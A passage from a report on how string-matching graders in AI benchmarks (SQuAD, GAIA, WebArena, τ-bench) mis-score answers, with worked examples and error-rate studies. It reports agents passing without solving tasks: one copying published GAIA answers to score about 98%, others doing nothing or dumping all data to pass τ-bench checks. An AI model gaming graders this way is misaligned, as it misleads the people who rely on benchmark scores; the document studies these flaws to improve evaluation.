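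$$1-\frac{1}{n}\ge t,\quad\text{which means}\quad n\ge\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

With $k$ wrong characters, the required length becomes $k/(1-t)$.

| Threshold | Length at which one wrong character passes | Length at which two pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 |

The same mistake can fail or pass depending on how much correct text surrounds it. With a threshold of 0.9, "1915" fails against "1914", as it should. If the reference is "28 July 1914", the response "28 July 1915" gets only one of twelve characters wrong, so it scores 0.92 and passes. If the reference is "The war began in July 1914", the same sentence with "1915" scores 0.96 and passes even at a threshold of 0.95.

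Longer answers can differ more seriously from the reference and still pass. "The drug is not safe" differs from "The drug is safe" by four characters, counting the space, and scores 0.8. At a threshold of 0.9, an answer with "not" inserted passes once it reaches 40 characters, and many sentences in this field are longer than that.

Short answers have the opposite problem. At 0.9, any answer of fewer than ten characters has to match exactly, which includes most surnames, cities and years. The ratio is more lenient about a missing or extra letter, which passes at 0.9 if the shorter string has at least five characters, so "Pekin" just passes. For a substituted letter, the ratio gives the same limits as the table.

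NAQT allows one error per word in typed quiz answers, which avoids part of this effect because a longer answer doesn't allow more errors in any single word. It also requires numbers to be exact, so an answer with the wrong year is rejected. A single percentage threshold for the whole string can't limit the errors in each word or require exact numbers.

### How authors choose a threshold

Koc used two thresholds in *Tiny QA Benchmark++*. The first was 0.75, which the paper attributes to common practice or early exploration. The paper also mentions an initial calibration with five human evaluations per item, which suggested that some answers with the right meaning would pass at 0.75 but fail exact match. This supports grading more leniently than exact match, but it doesn't show that 0.75 is the right threshold, because the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers would also pass.

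The second threshold came from a more systematic procedure, which treated exact match as the truth. For every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, Koc compared the edit-distance verdicts with the exact-match verdicts and calculated precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them. Koc repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The best threshold was 0.95, with an F1 of 1.000.

The procedure behind that result can only tune a lenient grader to imitate exact match. It counts an error whenever the lenient grader accepts a correct answer that exact match rejects, even though accepting such answers is the purpose of a lenient grader. The length rule also makes the perfect score unsurprising. At a threshold of 0.95, if the response and the reference are both shorter than 20 characters, the response can pass only by matching exactly. Most reference answers in the core set are single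 words, numbers or short phrases, and on those questions the calibrated grader is more or less exact match. Koc suggests a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for practical use, but the procedure can't help users choose within it because it would always select the stricter end.

Moving from exact match to a similarity threshold of 0.75 raised the eight models' average score by less than half a point on the 40-question English set and by nearly ten points on the Japanese set. On the core set of 52 English questions, the larger of two Ministral models beat the smaller by two questions under exact match but lost by one under the lenient rule.

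Koc interprets the extra credit as a sign that the models often gave answers close in meaning to the reference, particularly outside English. That may be right, and a grader that gave such answers no credit would be unfair to Japanese. But changing one character in a short answer can also produce a different word. Someone would have to read the newly accepted answers to tell whether the ten extra points corrected an error or introduced one.

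*Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) covers a task much closer to the one ANLS was designed for. Language models received 724 pages from eighteenth-century books, as images, machine-read text or both, and had to extract any Latin. The grader compared each word in the response with the reference words that were still unmatched, and accepted a pair if the edit distance was at most 20% of the reference word's length. Words of up to four letters therefore had to match exactly, words of five to nine letters could contain one error, and words of ten to fourteen could contain two.

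Wu and colleagues justified 0.2 as a common allowance for machine-read text, about one error in five characters. They also tried other values and found that most models' scores rose fastest up to about 0.2. This fits with scanning errors usually changing a letter or two, but it is weak evidence that the accepted pairs are right, because loosening the rule generally raises the score whether the new matches are misread copies of the same word or different words. Some models' scores kept rising beyond 0.2, but they stopped there because a looser rule might excuse real errors and blur differences between systems. They also had no separate set of pages for tuning their settings.

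The allowance probably does little harm in this task. At 0.2, "dominum" matches "dominus", but either form shows that the system found the Latin on the page, which is what the task tests. The same threshold would be much harder to defend in a test of Latin grammar, because the ending shows the word's role in the sentence. The rule can also be too strict. On one badly scanned page, the reference text was so garbled that the grader missed what was essentially a complete match.

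Rajasekhar and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on a different problem, whether a disguised speech recording still reveals names, places and dates. They ran speech-recognition software on the disguised audio and counted a name as leaked if a similar enough string appeared in the transcript. Below a RapidFuzz ratio of 0.4, nearly every name counted as leaked, however heavily they had disguised the recording. The share of leaked names fell sharply between 0.4 and 0.6, and by 0.9 the results were close to exact matching. They suggest 0.6 to 0.8 as a reasonable compromise.

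This test can reveal a threshold that is far too loose. If a badly scrambled recording is scored as leaking almost everything, the grader is probably picking up chance overlap between short strings. Benchmark authors could run a similar check by grading responses against the reference answers to other questions and counting how many pass. Chance overlap is easier to detect than wrong answers that closely resemble the right one, such as "Iraq" for "Iran", which still passes at a threshold of 0.75. Rajasekhar and colleagues leave open whether a threshold in their range matches what a listener could work out, and say that human studies may be needed.

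None of these calibrations included a count of false accepts and false rejects at the chosen threshold, judged against human verdicts. An audit of thresholds for matching citation titles did include one. With such counts, authors could choose a threshold based on which error does more damage in their test, then check it on responses they hadn't used to choose it. Without them, we know how much difference a threshold of 0.75 or 0.95 allows, but not what share of wrong answers it accepts.

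## Text clean-up, substring search and word overlap

A grader can be lenient without a similarity threshold. Many programs that report "exact match" clean up the response and the reference answer first, then accept the response if the two are identical. Other graders accept a response that contains the reference answer, or give credit for shared words. Each rule accepts different kinds of wrong answer, which a reader can usually identify from the code.

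### Exact match after clean-up

SQuAD, the benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, has clean-up rules that several later benchmarks copied. Its official scoring script, which is on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, changes each answer in four steps:

1. Convert all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Replace "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as separate words.
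4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space and trim the ends.

After the clean-up, the script checks whether the response equals any of the reference answers. The clean-up correctly lets "the Nile" match "Nile" and "Washington, D.C." match "Washington DC".

They also let "hepatitis" match "hepatitis A". Step 1 produces "hepatitis a", step 3 removes the "a" as an article, and step 4 trims the leftover space. The script then reports an exact match, although the response has lost the letter that identifies the disease. Step 2 also turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", a dose ten times as large, by deleting the decimal point.

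The same four steps cause other collisions. "4.0" becomes "40", so it matches 40 and fails against 4. The programming languages C++ and C# both become "c". "CO" (carbon monoxide) and "Co" (cobalt) both become "co", and the band The Who and the WHO both become "who". If the reference answer is just "A", as it might be for a question about blood groups, the clean-up leaves an empty string, so an empty response counts as an exact match. The script's word-overlap score for that pair is still 0, because there are no words to share.

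The same clean-up causes some false rejects. The script deletes hyphens without adding a space, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and doesn't match "s block". That probably explains one of the failures that Kamalloo and colleagues found. Python's standard punctuation list also omits the en dash, which is often used in ranges, so "1914–18" (with an en dash) and "1914-18" (with a hyphen) still differ after clean-up.

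On SQuAD, these collisions probably do little harm. *SQuAD* (2016) states that both of its scores ignore punctuation and articles, and the systems it tested copied their answers out of a passage. Such a system could give "1.5 mg" for "15 mg" only if the passage contained both doses. But the scorers for ReCoRD, another reading test, and SCROLLS, a collection of tasks on long documents, also borrow functions from the SQuAD script. If the same code were used to grade a medical quiz that systems answer from memory, a misplaced decimal point would be a likely mistake, and the grader couldn't detect it. Before testing any system, benchmark authors can run the clean-up on the reference answers and check whether any lose a letter, sign or decimal point that matters.

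### The GAIA scorer

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web, read files and use other tools. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote each question to have one short correct answer. They instruct systems to leave out articles and abbreviations, and to write numbers without commas or units unless the question asks for them. Their paper, *GAIA*, calls the comparison between a system's answer and the correct one "quasi exact match". *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent tested with GAIA, drops the "quasi" and calls the measure "exact match accuracy".

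The scorer on Hugging Face picks one of three rules according to the form of the reference answer.

If the reference is a number, the scorer removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the response, converts the rest to a number and requires the two to be equal. So "$1,250" passes for 1250 and "4.0" passes for 4, but "17 km" fails against 17 because the scorer can't convert it. The scorer also removes decimal commas, which are used in much of Europe, so "1,5" becomes 15 and wrongly passes if the reference is 15. It replaces any response that it can't convert with infinity, which is harmless unless a reference answer is "infinity", in which case every response in words would pass.

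If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits both texts at those marks, requires the same number of items, and compares them in order, so a correct list in a different order fails. It compares numerical items as numbers. For other items, it ignores spaces and capitalization but not punctuation.

This rule can also reject a response for following instructions. One of Mialon and colleagues' sample questions asks for an astronaut's last name and his minutes in space, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The printed reference answer is "White; 5876". A response of "White; 5,876" would follow the instructions but fail, because the scorer would split it at the semicolon and the comma into three items, while the reference has only two.

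Every other reference answer counts as a plain string. The scorer removes all spaces and punctuation from both texts, converts them to lower case and checks that they are equal. Unlike the SQuAD script, it keeps articles. Two programs that people describe as exact match can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same response:

| Reference answer | Response | Correct? | SQuAD script | GAIA scorer |
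|---|---|---|---|---|
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | no | accepts | rejects |
| 15 mg | 1.5 mg | no | accepts | accepts |
| 40 | 4.0 | no | accepts | rejects |
| C++ | C# | no | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | 4.0 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| seagull | sea gull | yes | rejects | accepts |
| Nile | the Nile | yes | accepts | rejects |

A comment in the GAIA code gives the "sea gull" example as the reason for removing spaces. In *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user pointed out that the scorer accepts "THESE A GULL GLIDED PEACEFULLY TO MY CHAIR" for "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." A maintainer replied that this was not an issue for GAIA's actual answers, which are short runs of words. Even with the spaces wrong, a system would need to have understood the question to produce the right letters.

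That is a reasonable defence of ignoring spaces, since few wrong answers differ from the right one only in spacing. But the user had taken the sentence from a question in GAIA's validation set that tests whether a system can put spaces in the right places. A system could copy the unsolved letters from the question and be marked correct. The maintainer conceded that she had missed this question when designing the scorer, and reopened the discussion.

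One question can be enough to reorder a ranking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks, ran GAIA on 165 questions, so each was worth 0.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64.2% with the same agent software, a difference of one question. There is no sign that the seagull question caused this difference.

In April 2026, Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had built an agent that scored about 98% on GAIA without solving any of the tasks. That score does not measure how often GAIA's clean-up errs. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 of their questions and withheld the other 300, and an agent that finds and copies a published answer would pass even the strictest comparison. Collisions alone are unlikely to produce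 such a high score, because a colliding response must still contain nearly all the right characters in the right order. Keeping answers secret helps prevent copying, but reducing collisions requires a change to the scorer.

### Searching for the answer inside the response

The main advantage of substring search is that it lets a system answer in a full sentence. This suits agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and then report in their own words.

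WebArena tests agents on tasks in working copies of websites. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on one such agent, 176 WebArena tasks use substring search and only 45 use exact match. A third rule, "fuzzy_match", uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same, according to *WebChoreArena* (2025), and doesn't measure edit distance as its name might suggest. In llmp, a small Python package, a function of the same name accepts two texts if either one contains the other, so the single letter "k" would pass for "Peking".

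In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend three checks for any benchmark that uses substring search. The benchmark should handle words such as "not", give no credit to a system that lists every possible answer, and use reference answers complex enough that a guess won't match them. They judge that WebArena fails all three.

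Substring search passes any response that contains the reference answer, even if the response denies that answer or lists it among other guesses. If the reference answer is "Peking", then "Beijing was never called Peking" and "Nanking, Peking or Canton" both pass. A longer list can only help, because each added guess might match and none can undo an earlier match. Extra text usually lowers the chance of passing under exact match or edit distance. Substring search has no such penalty, so it favours long responses, whether or not a system is trying to exploit the grader.

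The danger of a short reference answer is that it will turn up by accident. Suppose the reference is "4" and the response contains 20 random digits. The chance that at least one of them is a 4 is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The chance of an accidental match falls to about 17% for a given two-digit number and about 0.2% for a four-digit number. Real responses aren't random digits, but they often include prices, dates and order numbers, and a one-digit answer can easily match a digit in one of those by accident.

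Many accidental matches happen inside a longer word or number, so *TimeWarp* (2026), another test of web agents, counts a match only if it begins and ends at a word boundary. The invented responses below are all wrong, but simple substring search accepts every one.

| Reference answer | Wrong response | With word boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | rejected |
| Niger | Nigeria | rejected |
| legal | illegal | rejected |
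| Sudan | South Sudan | accepted |
| 5 | 2.5 | accepted |
| Peking | It was never called Peking | accepted |
| Peking | Nanking, Peking or Canton | accepted |

The decimal passes because a full stop normally counts as a boundary. *TimeWarp* avoids this by grading numerical answers with a separate rule that converts "thirteen" or "57.7 million" to a number and compares values. It also has a rule that fails any response containing specified text. Listing Nanking and Canton as forbidden answers would fail the response that names all three cities, but it would also fail the correct answer "Peking, not Nanking". The bare denial in the sixth row would still pass, since the only city it names is the right one.

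### Required text in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test agents as customer-service staff for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The final mark is the product of two checks:

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of required text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items but can do only one of these, and asks how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and sends messages that contain "54.04" and "41.64".

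This grader is less likely to pass a failed attempt than a plain substring test, because the reference strings are four-digit amounts that an agent is unlikely to produce by chance, and an agent can't earn the mark just by what it says. But an agent that returned the bottle and mixed up the two savings when telling the customer would still pass, because the grader looks for each amount without checking what the agent said it was. Yao and colleagues accept that a mark of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that makes the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's rules require.

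Some tasks have much weaker protection against false passes. Zhu and colleagues found tasks where the database should stay unchanged and the required text is trivial, such as "4". An agent can pass these by sending the customer all the data it can find. Other tasks require no text. For instance, a customer might ask to cancel a ticket that can't be refunded, and the agent is supposed to check the booking and refuse. An agent that does nothing also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged.

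Zhu and colleagues measured both weaknesses with agents that made no attempt to help:

| Agent | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Difference | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The 38% has attracted attention because it is higher than the roughly 35% that Yao and colleagues reported for an agent built on GPT-4o. But string matching plays no part in it, because the tasks involved require no text. The fault is that the test can't distinguish a justified refusal from silence. Zhu and colleagues also describe the 40% as an overestimate that comes from letting agents list every answer. Only the last row of the table depends on substring search, and it amounts to one airline task and about four retail tasks.

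Neither figure measures how much a real agent's score is inflated. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it isn't refundable and explains this to the customer deserves to pass, even though the silent agent passes the same task. To measure the inflation, someone would have to read the transcripts of successful runs and count those that didn't deserve to pass.

Researchers have since repaired parts of the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out tasks with faults such as past dates that make the requested action impossible, and its main results use only the remaining tasks.

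### Errors in both directions on WebArena

In WebArena, Zhu and colleagues found that substring search checks only whether the reference answer appears in a response, so an agent can pass by copying out the contents of a web page. They estimate the resulting overestimate of agents' performance at 1.4% to 5.2%, but they are inconsistent about the cause. In their introduction they attribute the 5.2% to string matching, while in their detailed findings they attribute it to a combination of listed answers and an unreliable model judge. Their worked example is a judge's mistake. Asked how long a walk followed by a drive would take, an agent answered 45 minutes and 8 minutes. The judge accepted this although the correct total was 63 minutes, whereas a string grader looking for "63" would have rejected it.

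Other researchers have found WebArena's graders too strict. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, replaced substring search and repaired faulty tasks, and reports about 11% fewer false rejects on one agent. Because those changes were made together, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of string matching. A rule can be far too lenient about extra text and also too strict about wording. For example, a search for "January" accepts a page that names all twelve months but rejects "Jan".

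The replacement requires agents to return a structured answer with labelled fields. In an example from the software's manual, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent has to report how many orders a shop received in each month from January to May. It returns five pairs of months and counts, with the months written as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". Because the fields are labelled, the grader can convert the months to full lower-case names and compare the counts as numbers. An agent can no longer pass by adding text around the answer, and the grader no longer marks "Jan" as a mistake. However, somebody has to define the fields for every task, and an agent that can't produce the format fails even if it has the right answer.

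*Surfer 2* replaces WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five model judges. The paper argues that this catches wrong answers that happen to contain the reference and accepts small variations that exact match would reject. It also corrects 71 tasks. Both changes may well be improvements, but they mean that *Surfer 2*'s score and older WebArena scores come from different tests.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had human reviewers check every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark. They changed a failure to a success if the agent had clearly met the task's requirements and the grader had been too strict about format or wording. The paper keeps both the original and corrected scores, so readers can see how much the grader mattered. However, the correction can only raise a score. A run that passed only because its answer happened to contain the right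 string still counts as a success, so the corrected score is a biased estimate of how often the agents succeeded.

### Token F1 and ROUGE-L

Word-overlap scores avoid some of the trouble with long responses by counting the extra words against them. For token F1, the SQuAD script cleans up both texts and splits them into words. If the response has $m$ words, the reference has $n$ and they share $s$, precision is $s/m$, recall is $s/n$, and the score is

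$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\frac{s}{m}\cdot\frac{s}{n}}{\frac{s}{m}+\frac{s}{n}}=\frac{2s}{m+n}$$

When a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the highest score.

Suppose the reference answer is "vitamin D deficiency" and the response is "vitamin B12 deficiency". Both have three words and they share two, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, even though the word that differs determines the treatment.

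The clean-up can also raise the score of a wrong answer. If the response is "vitamin A deficiency", the script deletes the "A" as an article and compares "vitamin deficiency" with "vitamin D deficiency". The score rises to 0.8, which is higher than the score for the equally wrong "vitamin B12 deficiency".

F1 is still useful for its original purpose in *SQuAD*. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and reported 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from including or omitting a non-essential phrase, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and partial credit is fair in such cases. F1 is harder to defend when a benchmark uses a threshold to convert it into a verdict of correct or incorrect.

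The effect of such a threshold depends on the length of the answer. If the reference is one word and a correct response has $m$ words, F1 is $2/(m+1)$. At a threshold of 0.5, the response passes only if it has three words or fewer, not counting articles. A correct ten-word sentence scores 0.18. An answer of $n$ words that differs from a reference of the same length by one word scores $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.9 for ten words. So token F1, like edit distance, has the weakness that a serious error lowers the score less when more correct text surrounds it. Token F1 also penalises correct but wordy answers to short questions.

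Token F1 takes no account of word order. "Brazil beat Germany" and "Germany beat Brazil" contain the same three words, so they score 1.0 against each other. ROUGE-L, a measure first devised for grading automatic summaries, was designed to notice order. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, then

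$$P=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

This is the common version, which weights precision and recall equally. For the two football results, the longest shared series is a single word, so ROUGE-L is 0.33 where token F1 was 1.0. For the two vitamins, it is "vitamin … deficiency", and the score stays at 0.67. ROUGE-L also gives 0.89 to "The drug is not safe" against "The drug is safe", because all four reference words appear in the right order. Hallucination researchers have used ROUGE-L to label answers as right or wrong, even though a summary may still be decent with one word in ten wrong, while a single wrong word in a three-word answer may name the wrong disease.

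### Numbers with a margin

For numerical answers, a grader can compare values instead of characters and allow a margin of error. If the reference for the distance to the Moon is 384,400 km, a 1% margin reasonably accepts 385,000 km. The same margin is useless for years. One per cent of 1914 is 19 years, so any year from 1895 to 1933 would pass as the start of the First World War. Even 0.1% would accept 1913 and 1915. A percentage margin makes sense when zero means none of something, but a calendar's starting point is a convention. In the Hebrew calendar, the war began in 5674, so a 1% margin would allow an error of 57 years.

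A percentage margin is also zero when the reference answer is zero, so graders often combine it with a small fixed allowance. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) does this for tasks in which a language model writes a program to analyse an electricity grid. It requires whole numbers to match exactly and allows a margin only for decimals, which would also prevent a wrong year from passing because it is close to the right one. *TimeWarp* requires equality unless a task states its own tolerance.

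Wu, Wang and Fan compared two ways of helping the models, one that supplied relevant documentation and one that only asked for repairs after an error. Engineers then checked the programs in cases where both methods had produced an acceptable number. They confirmed that the program had carried out the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the documentation and 66% with repairs alone. In the remaining cases, the number was close enough but the engineers couldn't confirm the analysis behind it. A narrower margin would not necessarily have caught these cases.

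## How often string graders are wrong

All the rules described so far accept some wrong answers. But in open-domain question answering, where a system gets a factual question and no passage to read, string graders reject right answers much more often than they accept wrong ones. Two studies from 2023 showed this by comparing the program's grades with people's grades for the same answers. The systems in those studies are long out of date, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same pattern.

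### Two studies from 2023

In the comparison of twelve systems described earlier, Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge each of 1,490 distinct answers to NQ-Open questions without knowing which system had produced it. The judges could use a search engine, and a third person settled their disagreements. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, a third of the 1,490, and the average score was 24 points higher under their judgments than under exact match.

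About half of the 493 said the same thing as a reference answer in different words. Another fifth answered questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the benchmark listed only some of them. In 15% of cases, the response was either more or less precise than the reference, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Faults in the benchmark explain most of the rest. For example, NQ-Open wrongly gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so a system that correctly answers "Mestizos" would get no credit under any comparison rule.

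Exact match also put the systems in the wrong order. When given 64 example questions first, InstructGPT came eleventh of the twelve by exact match, with 33.9%, and first by human judgement, with 75.8%. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.23 between exact match and the human verdicts. Most of that disagreement comes from InstructGPT. Without its two entries, the published scores give a tau of 0.66 for the remaining ten systems. Researchers had built those ten for benchmarks of this kind, and they answer in short phrases. Exact match was passable for comparing them with each other, but very poor for comparing them with a wordier language model.

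The study by Kamalloo and colleagues could not detect false accepts, because it added every answer that people accepted to the reference list and then rescored the systems. A score could rise but never fall. A response of "K'iche", for example, would still have been marked correct.

They repeated the exercise on CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions whose reference answers are search patterns that allow for several wordings. The grader underestimated the systems by 9.9 points on average. The gap was probably smaller partly because of the patterns, but the set's compilers had also discarded ambiguous and outdated questions.

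Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used far more questions and counted both right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted. They asked five systems 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. FiD, the oldest system, looks up passages and writes a short answer, which they graded by exact match. The other four were chat-style language models that answer in sentences, so they graded these by substring search. The researchers then marked every answer themselves. On samples of 500, a second marker agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.86 or higher.

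The table gives percentages. "Recall" is the share of right answers that the string grader accepted.

| System | Natural Questions: people | String grader | Recall | TriviaQA: people | String grader | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 90.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 76.2 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 90.8 |
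| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 90.6 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 89.9 |

On Natural Questions, the string grader ranked the systems in the same order as human judges, except that it put FiD ahead of ChatGPT-3.5. The judges had ChatGPT-3.5 about four points ahead, but the grader accepted only 76% of its correct answers, compared with 85% of FiD's. On TriviaQA, the grader accepted about 90% of every system's correct answers, so all five scores fell by roughly eight points and the order stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that no automatic grader ranked the systems as people did. This is true for Natural Questions, but string matching produced the same ranking as the human judges in their TriviaQA results.

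FiD had the highest recall on Natural Questions even though it faced the stricter rule. Wang and colleagues had trained it for the task, so it had probably learned to phrase answers the way the references do. A sentence from a chat model can differ from the reference in more ways. For example, "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010" fails a substring search for "8 September 2010". Such mismatches are less likely on TriviaQA, because the answer to a quiz question is usually a single name and the benchmark also stores alternative names. That would explain why all five systems lost about the same share there, though the study didn't test this.

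### Measurements on newer systems

Exact match is still too strict on at least one recent benchmark, even though current models follow instructions about answer format much better than InstructGPT did. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 configurations of language models on 6,191 riddles in 51 languages, most with a reference answer of one to four words. They found that exact match missed many valid answers and changed the ranking of the models.

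Native speakers labelled answers that covered 59% of the responses, and fixed rules and two model judges marked most of the rest. The finding may rest partly on the model judges, although Nguyen and colleagues checked them against people. Exact match is also more likely to err on riddles in dozens of languages than on English trivia, because many of those languages change a noun's ending depending on the sentence.

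*CUS-QA* (2025) found that on written questions about local knowledge, the scores that several word- and character-overlap measures gave to whole systems correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness. *CUS-QA* attributes this to most of the answers being names, since a matching name is stronger evidence of a right answer than a matching word is of a good summary. This is consistent with the results on the riddles, because a correlation ignores any shortfall that all systems share. A grader can therefore reject many right answers and still tell the better system from the worse one, as happened on TriviaQA.

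Programs that check answers to mathematics problems are more sophisticated, and many can work out that 1/2 equals 0.5, but their errors are still mostly rejections of right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic graders used in training language models. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, and the checkers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

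*TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format but were rejected by such a checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of them were correct and were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct. It did worst on lists and free text.

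In both cases a language model decided which answers were right. *TinyV* reports a manual review of 200 of its model's verdicts, but any wrong answers that the Gemini model accepted would make the 22.2% look worse than it is. The checker in *General-Reasoner* also builds on a library written for mathematics, and many of the questions came from other subjects. Its result shows how a grader can perform outside the task it suits, so it is a poor guide to string graders in general.

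### How many wrong answers pass

False accepts are rarer than false rejects in these studies, but they are usually reported as a share of all answers, which makes them look rarer still. Wang and colleagues found that 1.1% of all answers from the five systems on Natural Questions were false accepts and 14.7% were false rejects. Only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, and most of the answers were right, so the share of wrong answers that passed was higher, at about 4%.

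Individual systems differ widely from the average. The published precision and scores imply that the grader passed about 9% of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers and 8% of Bing Chat's, but under 1% for each of the other three systems. When a system is usually right, a grader can have very high precision and still pass a good part of the system's wrong answers. On TriviaQA, Bing Chat was wrong on only about a tenth of the questions. The grader passed about a tenth of those wrong answers, yet 98.7% of the Bing Chat answers it accepted were right.

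Wang and colleagues describe typical cases as answers that contain the reference but deny it or use it as only part of a different claim. Similarity thresholds let wrong answers through for another reason, and Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, measured how often. They asked language models to write a paragraph on a scientific topic and then list references for it. To find out whether a cited work exists, their program, CiteVal, searches for its title in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications. It compares the title with the ten closest results and accepts the citation if the best match reaches a similarity threshold. (A citation can also pass by its digital identifier, but only 6 of the 115 in the audit had one.)

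One annotator then checked 115 citations from two models by hand and found that 34 were real. The table compares the annotator's labels with the program's at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Real, accepted | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected | Real, rejected | Share of invalid citations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 24 | 57 | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | 31 | 8 | 73 | 3 | 10% |
| 95% | 28 | 5 | 76 | 6 | 6% |

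The 95% row is calculated from the reported recall of 82.4% and the statement that accuracy matched the 90% setting, assuming the two accuracies were exactly equal. At 80%, 24 of the 57 citations the program accepted (42%) were invalid. Abu Ahmad and colleagues chose 90%, which gives the same total number of errors as 95% but with more false accepts and fewer false rejects.

With only 81 invalid citations, 8 false accepts would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%, even if the citations were independent. They aren't fully independent, because they came from two models writing on ten topics, so the real uncertainty is greater. The program also extracted 11 titles incorrectly before comparing anything, which may have caused some of the errors.

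Even so, 10% is a lot for a threshold that sounds strict. The rate is probably high largely because CiteVal compares each invented title with the most similar real titles it can find among millions, and language models invent titles that sound like real ones. Suppose a model cites the nonexistent "Deep learning for deepfake detection: a survey", and the register contains "Deep learning for deepfake detection: a review". Their RapidFuzz ratio is 0.93, so the citation passes at 90% and fails at 95%.

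At 90%, there are more false accepts than false rejects, the reverse of the pattern in open-domain question answering, mostly because 81 of the 115 citations were invalid. The program erred at similar rates on both kinds of citation, wrongly accepting 10% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejecting 9% of the real ones.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) sorted wrong answers by how closely they resemble the right one, which none of the studies above did. The task was to decide whether two company names on United States government contracts belong to companies with the same ultimate owner. A wrong pair matched a company with another company's owner. Gupta drew some wrong pairs at random and chose others because the two names shared a distinctive word.

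The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five methods accepted, with each threshold chosen beforehand on separate data. The last column covers correct pairs whose names differ but share a distinctive word.

| Method | Random wrong pairs | Wrong pairs sharing a word | Right pairs sharing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after clean-up | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Character similarity | 0.0 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
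| Word overlap | 0.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Overlap of three-letter runs | 0.0 | 4.6 | 49.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.0 | 6.5 | 64.3 |

No method accepted a measurable share of the random pairs. The false accepts came from pairs of similar names. Some of these may not be errors, because the register's record of the correct owners relies on what companies reported about themselves. Two versions of the register listed substantively different owners for 18.5% of the 248 companies that Gupta could compare. But mistakes in the register could explain the whole difference between random and similar pairs only if they were concentrated among similar names.

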